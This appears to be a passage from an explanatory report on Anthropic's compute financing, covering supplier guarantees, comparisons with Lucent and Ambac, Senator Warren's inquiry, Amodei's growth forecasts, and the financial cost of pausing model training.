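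If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would also lose the profit it makes from Anthropic just when it needed money to cover the guarantees. Broadcom's forecasts are therefore a poor measure of how much it could pay.

### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google have guaranteed much less of Anthropic's debt than Broadcom has, but they own large stakes in Anthropic and have sold it years of cloud services. The table spreads Anthropic's minimum payments evenly over each contract and applies each cloud business's recent margin, which was 39% for Amazon and, according to Stratechery, 36% for Google.

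| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Cash invested in Anthropic | $18.0 billion | $33.3 billion |
| Value of the stake at $83 a share | $289 billion | $147 billion |
| Minimum payments still to come at the end of 2029 | $70 billion | $59 billion |
| Profit on those payments | $27 billion | $21 billion |

Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are the largest amount at risk, but losing that value would do the least harm. The two companies have not spent their gains on the stakes, and most of the drop would be a paper loss. If Amazon still held its rollover notes, it would also have a lender's claim of up to about $5.2 billion, ranking ahead of shareholders.

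Losing Anthropic's cloud payments would hurt Amazon and Google more if demand for AI had fallen everywhere, because they would still have to pay for idle data centers. If Anthropic had only lost customers to a competitor, the two companies could rent the same capacity to that competitor.

Google might also have to pay on its guarantees of the data center debt, and in a slump it would have less use for the buildings it could take over.

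Both companies already spend more cash than their operations bring in, and both have turned to investors for money. Amazon's shortfall was $42.4 billion over 12 months. Stratechery counted $194 billion of debt raised by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle in 2026 by early July, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Demand for the bonds fell from five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice the amount for more recent issues.

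Amazon and Google could recover much of their cash flow by building fewer data centers, so negative cash flow does not mean that they are close to failing. But those cuts would hurt their suppliers. Capital spending by seven large AI infrastructure companies reached $574 billion through June 2026, up from about $243 billion at the end of 2024, according to KBRA's *AI Credit*. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta accounted for about 89% of it. If they cut back, Broadcom would lose other sales as well as Anthropic's.

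### How one shock reaches many balance sheets

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, told Shao that "separate contracts can transmit the same underlying demand shock across multiple balance sheets." He argued that a guarantee makes each loan safer, but that the system as a whole becomes more concentrated and harder to assess.

Some made-up numbers show how both can be true. Suppose a tenant has a 5% chance of defaulting and its guarantor has a 1% chance of being unable to pay. If the two risks were unrelated, both would happen in 0.05% of cases. But suppose a slump bad enough to ruin the tenant also raises the guarantor's chance of being unable to pay to 20%. The lender would then be unprotected in 1% of cases. That is a fifth of the risk it would face without a guarantee, but 20 times what it would expect if it treated the two risks as unrelated.

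The danger grows when one company guarantees many loans. If Broadcom also backs its planned financing for OpenAI, and weak demand hurts OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time, lenders to both might seek payment from Broadcom in the same year.

Semafor compares such guarantees with those of Ambac and MBIA, two insurers that backed more than $1 trillion of debt before the 2008 financial crisis. Investors treated that debt as very safe because both insurers had the highest credit rating. Then many of the mortgage securities they had insured went bad at once, and Ambac later went bankrupt. Broadcom is in a much stronger position because it makes its money from chips and software, and its guarantees equal less than two years of free cash flow. The comparison is more useful as a warning to lenders who rely on a guarantor's credit rating without checking what else it has guaranteed.

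Stratechery warns that losses could build up unnoticed, because suppliers' guarantees are bringing in insurers and pension funds, which want safe investments and often hold assets that have no daily market price. It cites the precedent of Jay Cooke, the American banker who financed the Northern Pacific railroad by selling bonds to the public and using his bank's deposits between sales. In September 1873 he ran out of buyers, and his bank's failure set off a financial panic. Anthropic's vehicles are less exposed to a shortage of buyers, because lenders have already committed most of the money for the racks.

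### Is the spending circular?

Critics say suppliers are paying for their own sales. 财联社, a Chinese financial news agency, calls Broadcom's relationship with Anthropic a typical example of the AI industry's circular spending. It quotes Robert Leitao, a managing partner at Rothschild, who sees a concentrated bet on whether two companies can earn enough to support all the financing already in place.

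The charge applies to some arrangements more than others. When Broadcom accepts notes instead of rent, it supplies both the equipment and the credit, and no outsider has judged whether the deal is sound. In the October lease, the cash comes from banks and Blackstone, which assessed the deal and demanded better terms. Google and Amazon have invested money in Anthropic, which has promised to spend several times that amount with them.

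Customers still supply far more of the money than the charge implies. Amazon, Google and the other suppliers have invested at least $67 billion in Anthropic, which would cover about 7% of its commitments, or nearly all of the first year's payments. Anthropic's sales more than cover its current compute bill, so the suppliers' money matters mainly for future capacity.

Some of those customers also supply Anthropic or invest in it. Microsoft buys Claude for its employees, sells cloud services to Anthropic and owns shares in Anthropic. Without a breakdown of revenue by customer, outsiders cannot tell how much comes from companies with such ties.

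Defenders of the financing also point to its safeguards. Van Nieuwerburgh agreed that cash-rich suppliers with large businesses outside AI can absorb losses. Broadcom's software sales were growing by 9% a year and its sales of non-AI chips by 6%. Each guarantee is capped, but Broadcom has not capped the total. Broadcom's exposure falls as Anthropic pays rent in cash, but not if Anthropic pays in notes or Broadcom signs new guarantees.

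### The precedent of Lucent

Lucent, an American maker of telephone and network equipment, tested some of the same safeguards about 25 years ago. During the internet boom, it lent young telecom companies money to buy its products. By late 2000, it had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, equal to roughly a quarter of its annual revenue.

One of these customers was Winstar, which sold wireless internet and phone connections to businesses. Lucent had agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. In the spring of 2001, Lucent refused to advance more money, and Winstar went bankrupt within weeks. Other young telecom companies failed around the same time because they had all built networks for demand that came too slowly.

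Lucent had capped its financing commitments and had large, established customers such as AT&T, but neither protected it much, because the established phone companies cut their spending too. Its revenue fell by more than half in two years, and it lost about $28 billion over its 2001 and 2002 financial years. That was more than three times the total financing it had promised customers, so bad loans can explain only part of the loss. Most of it came from the collapse in sales and the write-downs and job cuts that followed.

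Broadcom has promised far more than Lucent did in proportion to its size. Its guarantees equal about 80% of its annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate, or about 127% if the notes are included. But Broadcom has secured the guarantees on equipment and generates much more cash than Lucent did. Anthropic is also a stronger borrower than Winstar was, because it has $249 billion in cash and its sales exceed its compute costs.

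Lucent's experience therefore gives some support to both sides. Broadcom is better able to survive bad loans than Lucent was, but a supplier's other businesses offer little protection if their customers cut spending at the same time. Broadcom's software business would help in an AI slump, but its sales of AI chips to Google and OpenAI probably would not.

### Senator Warren's inquiry

On 27 October 2026, the day after Anthropic published its prospectus, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Dario Amodei with questions about the offering and AI safety. Common Dreams headlined its report, *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns* (2026), with her warning that Anthropic could leave "Americans holding the bag". The Senate Banking Committee's *Minority Press Releases* (2026) lists the letter under a title that quotes Anthropic's disclosure about "existential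 risks to humanity".

Warren asked Anthropic to explain its non-cancelable commitments and its ties with large technology companies (杨, 2026, *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*). She also asked how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it. Outsiders would need that figure to judge how circular the spending is.

She set a deadline of 3 November. Anthropic does not appear to have answered publicly, but its amended prospectus of 2 November covered part of her question about commitments by giving their total and how much of that total either side might be able to end. The offering went ahead on schedule. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* (2026) reported that Warren and other critics were still warning of risks to the global financial system on the day trading began.

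Scherer argues more directly that workers and retirees will bear the losses, through their retirement savings, if Anthropic cannot pay. He counts at least $582 billion of non-cancelable commitments to Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft, against $96 billion of cash. The cash figure predates the share sale and excludes short-term investments, so it now understates Anthropic's reserves by more than half.

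Ordinary savers are exposed to a fall in AI demand. From 21 December, anyone whose retirement plan holds a Nasdaq-100 fund will own some Anthropic stock. The same fund already holds Broadcom, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD, so a fall in demand would hit many of its largest holdings at once. Savers may also have money in the chip leases through an insurer or a pension fund, usually without knowing it.

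Regulators do not know the full extent of this exposure either. In January, a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), warned that AI and technology companies would need outside financing for $1.6 trillion of nearly $3 trillion in expected data center spending, much of it from private credit and other complex sources. The AI Bubble Transparency Act, a bill announced in June, would require the Treasury's Office of Financial Research to collect data on AI-related debt and shares from banks, insurers and private credit funds, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Officials could then see whether the institutions that lent to Anthropic's vehicles also hold large amounts of its suppliers' debt.

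## Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" and whether it can be financed

Dario Amodei expects businesses to buy far more AI than they do now because he thinks it will become capable of almost any intellectual work. He described such AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Anthropic should be able to pay its compute bills easily if this AI arrives and earns money on schedule, but if the money comes a few years late, the company may have to pay most of them from savings and new borrowing.

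### What the phrase means

Amodei describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and programming. It could do anything a person can do at a computer, work alone on a task for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots. He calls it a country because so many copies would run at once. Training such a model takes a great many chips, and Amodei expected the same chips to be able to run millions of copies afterwards, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies could work on separate problems or together on one.

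Amodei thought major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as often, but he did not expect instant results, because cells take time to grow, clinical trials take years, and some of the data scientists need does not exist yet. These delays also matter to Anthropic's lenders, because a new drug earns nothing until patients can buy it.

In 2024, Amodei wrote that this kind of AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could be only one to two years away, or considerably further. He based this mainly on scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers add compute and training tasks. He also pointed out that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next model. He thought one generation of AI might build the next by itself within one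 or two years. To convey the dangers, he asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027.

A month later, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90% confident of reaching the "country of geniuses" within ten years. He also had a hunch, which he put at about 50/50, that it would take only one to three years.

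### Why it needs so much compute

The returns to training compute are roughly logarithmic. A developer has to multiply its compute to get the same improvement again, so each new generation of models needs much more compute and costs more to train. Amodei told Patel that if a company already spent $50 billion a year on training, another $20 billion would improve its model only slightly.

Running the model also takes compute, because each copy occupies chips for as long as it works. Anthropic has not said how many copies of such a model its planned capacity could run. If its average bill of $117 billion a year after the first year paid for 50 million copies, each would cost $2,340 a year. If it paid for only one million, each would cost $117,000 a year, which is still cheap for a worker with the abilities Amodei describes.

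Anthropic could charge much more than that only if customers had few alternatives. Amodei expects this because few companies can afford to compete and their models differ. He compares the industry to a Cournot equilibrium, an economic model in which a few firms each choose how much to produce and prices stay above cost. Cheaper Chinese models weaken this argument, at least for work that does not need the best model.

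Amodei also gave Patel a simplified model of an AI company's finances. The company pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion of revenue. It uses the other half for training and research, and makes a profit of $50 billion. The table adds a year of weak demand and a year of strong demand, both with the same $100 billion compute bill.

| Revenue | Compute used to serve customers | Compute left for research | Profit or loss |
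|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $225 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion |

The company orders its compute before it knows how much its customers will want. If demand is weak, it loses money but has plenty of compute for research, while strong demand brings a large profit but leaves little compute for building the next model.

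Anthropic devotes much more than half of its compute to research. Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. These total more than the roughly $9 billion that Anthropic's compute costs per dollar of revenue imply, so the research figure may include other expenses. But even if total compute cost only $9 billion, research took nearly three-quarters of it. Anthropic could therefore serve many more customers with the chips it already pays for if it did less research.

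### What happens if the revenue comes a year late

Data centers take one to two years to build, so AI companies had to decide in 2025 how much compute they would want in 2027. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei called this a "real dilemma", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). Inside Anthropic, he called the widening range of possible revenue the "cone of uncertainty". Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reported that he did not know whether revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026.

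Amodei worked through an example with Patel two months later. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold each year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. On that forecast, Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, or $5 trillion in all. But if revenue was only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company from bankruptcy. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or reached the target a year late.

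Amodei was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after the "country of geniuses", but could not rule out five. Companies have to check security, train staff and rewrite old software before they can use a new model widely. So he could order too much compute even if he is right about when the AI arrives.

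A smaller example shows how this can ruin a company with a good business. Suppose the company has signed contracts for $100 billion of compute a year and has $20 billion of other costs. It expects revenue of $120 billion in the first year, doubling each year after that.

| Year | Costs | Revenue on time | Cash gained or lost | Revenue a year late | Cash gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 billion | $120 billion | nothing | $60 billion | −$60 billion |
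| 2 | $120 billion | $240 billion | +$120 billion | $120 billion | nothing |
| 3 | $120 billion | $480 billion | +$360 billion | $240 billion | +$120 billion |

Even with the delay, the company takes in $60 billion more than it spends over the three years, but it goes bankrupt in the first year unless it can raise $60 billion. Lenders would provide the money if they knew the revenue was coming, but in the first year they cannot tell whether it is late or will never arrive.

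The faster a company expects its revenue to grow, the more compute it seems able to afford, and the larger its shortfall if that growth comes a year late. If revenue is forecast to multiply by *g* each year and the company has committed all its expected revenue to compute, a one-year delay leaves it with 1/*g* of the money it needs. At *g* = 2 it is short by half, and at *g* = 10 by 90%.

Anthropic has taken a much smaller risk than the one in Amodei's example. A bill of $1 trillion a year would have been 100 times its revenue when he spoke. The average annual bill it has since committed to is about 1.7 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Its cash would last until late 2030 even if revenue did not grow, so a one-year delay in growth would not bankrupt it. Amodei told Patel that things "would have to go pretty badly" for Anthropic to be in financial trouble, and the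 share sale has made his claim more plausible. But Anthropic can still sign more contracts, and its commitments have grown more than eightfold since the end of 2025.

Amodei's forecasts have so far been too low. The third-quarter pace was already well above the $50 billion he had mentioned in December. In his simplified model, a company that orders too little compute does less research and makes more profit. Anthropic instead rented expensive short-term compute, and its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. Ordering too little therefore also hurt its finances, although a company can survive a thinner margin much more easily than a bill it cannot pay.

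### Is money the limit?

Epoch AI asked whether an AI company could raise enough money for its next data centers and chips, and concluded that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. Shao, who looked at how secure that money is, called Anthropic's financing precarious.

Epoch AI chose Anthropic as a test because lenders had to rely on growth that had not happened yet. Much of the nearly $50 billion of debt was arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's sales jumped. Lenders provided $4.5 billion of it without Broadcom's protection. Epoch AI expected later deals to become larger and cheaper as the early ones built a record of payments.

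The October chip lease was a first test of that prediction. It was larger than the June lease, and Broadcom backed a smaller share of it, but the junior lenders charged more. This one deal does not refute Epoch AI's longer-term expectation, because interest rates had risen generally and the June equipment had little payment record yet.

Loans that succeeded are also an incomplete measure of the supply of money. Lambda, one of Anthropic's suppliers, had trouble selling bonds for its Kansas City data center, and Nscale has promised only to try to find financing. A study of every project Anthropic needs, including those still without lenders, would probably have been less encouraging.

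Shao relies on the terms of the October lease and on Anthropic's own warnings. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's ability to expand its computing capacity may depend on whether a small number of cloud providers, partners and financiers remain willing and able to support it. Shao adds that a fall in demand could hurt all of these companies at once. That remains true, but two weeks after Shao's article, the share sale gave Anthropic a large reserve of cash that no supplier can withdraw. Anthropic is now much less likely to need emergency help in the next few years.

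The news about Anthropic's credit rating weakens Epoch AI's case only slightly, because Epoch AI's conclusion already depended on larger companies backing part of the debt. A junk rating makes Anthropic more reliant on that backing, since it would have fewer lenders if Broadcom and Google reached the limit of what they were willing to guarantee.

Anthropic's margin fell in the third quarter because customers wanted more than its long-term capacity could supply, and it had the money to rent more. It was short of chips and buildings that quarter, not cash, so its costs are better evidence for Epoch AI's argument than they first appear. The lower margin does leave less revenue to repay lenders, and would become a financing problem if it lasted.

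Epoch AI's conclusion therefore still holds for the next year or two, but it is much less certain at the scale Amodei foresees. He told Patel that the whole industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026, and that this was roughly tripling each year, to about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At the price of the racks in the June lease, the equipment for 2028 alone would cost about $3.5 trillion, excluding buildings. That is about 40% of the entire US market for investment-grade corporate bonds.

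Lenders are unlikely to provide such sums based on forecasts, so AI companies would have to pay for much of the equipment from their own revenue. They may be able to if the industry's revenue reaches trillions of dollars before 2030, as Amodei expects. If that revenue comes late, a shortage of money would slow construction, and fewer companies would be left with compute they could not pay for.

### Could Anthropic slow down while the bills fall due?

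Anthropic has already slowed down a little. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed the pre-training of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision.

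Six weeks of compute will cost Anthropic about $8 billion at the rate due over the first year, and it owes this whether or not it trains a model. If it paused training, it could use some of the chips to replace the expensive compute it has been renting, because it has been short of capacity for customers. A short delay in training might therefore even improve its margin, while a delay in releasing finished models would reduce its sales sooner. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

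*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. Investors might react differently to a delay long enough for competitors to overtake Claude. Amodei told Patel that a company that stopped training new models would fall behind and lose its customers.

Suppose Anthropic stopped training new models while its competitors continued, and its revenue fell at once to half the third-quarter pace. If it still paid for the compute it has contracted for and its other costs were unchanged, it would lose about $60 billion in the first year and, as larger bills fell due, $106 billion a year after that. Its cash would last until mid-2029, so it could afford to stop training for a year or so.

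If a safety decision reduced Anthropic's revenue, its contracts would give it little relief, since SpaceXAI's is the only one of its four largest cloud deals that it can leave at short notice. Some funding would also be at risk. Google can withhold money if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, and Broadcom's new capacity depends on Anthropic's commercial performance. None of the published terms makes an exception for such losses.

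An industry-wide pause would harm Anthropic less than pausing alone, because customers would have no better model to switch to. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason, as well as a safety reason, to want rules that also bind its competitors. Amodei has asked for such rules, including a block on training or releasing models above certain levels of ability unless safety has improved to match, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Even in an industry-wide pause, Anthropic would owe its suppliers for compute it had ordered in the expectation of growth.

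### Who can decide to stop

Anthropic's board has considerable freedom to put safety ahead of profit. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests with responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that this could lead some investors to pay less for the stock. The founders' special share also prevents outside shareholders from outvoting them on most matters.

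Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. He thinks the trust serves good corporate governance rather than AI safety. So in practice, a decision to stop would rest mainly with the founders.

This structure protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders but not from its creditors. Anthropic would owe its landlords and chip suppliers the same amount whatever the reason for a pause, and if it could not pay, its creditors and a bankruptcy court would have much influence over the company's future.

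In February 2026, Anthropic also gave itself more discretion over when to stop. It replaced a firm commitment to stop under certain conditions with one that applies only if it is leading the race and sees a material risk of catastrophe. Under the new policy, it would not have to stop if it believed it was behind, however dangerous its models were.

### What Anthropic tells investors and job candidates

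The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Kahn reported that Anthropic also told investors it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its compute commitments, though it expects its growth rate to decline.

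Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the prospectus, so that it sounds like a normal company. He takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's central plan is to have AI build better AI, that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this, and that it would not slow down alone. The delay Anthropic announced a month later shows that it will slow down alone for at least six weeks.

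Anthropic has since put a small restriction on that central plan. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research to improve later ones, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Two weeks would barely affect Anthropic's revenue, but a year's wait might determine whether the revenue arrived before its bills were due.

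When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He believes this pushes competitors to adopt the same practice, part of what he calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that the strategy works better for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Being ahead also requires a great deal of compute, so Anthropic's safety strategy adds to the bills that make stopping expensive.

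Amodei thinks that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also believes that AI can be built safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

Others had noticed the tension before the prospectus became public. Research & Development World reported that Anthropic argued in June that the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause work on the most advanced AI. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) pointed out that Amodei renewed his call for governments to be able to block dangerous systems just as the June chip lease was announced. A commentary titled *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* rejected the charge of hypocrisy because Anthropic had made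 a real sacrifice for one of its safety positions that spring, but asked whether it would keep doing so as a public company. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models.

Some critics want a pause much longer than six weeks. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but argued that AI research should stop as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the US is serious about a deal. He believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Anthropic could not pay its present bills through many years of falling revenue, so its suppliers and lenders would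 have to accept smaller or later payments, or a government would have to cover part of the cost.
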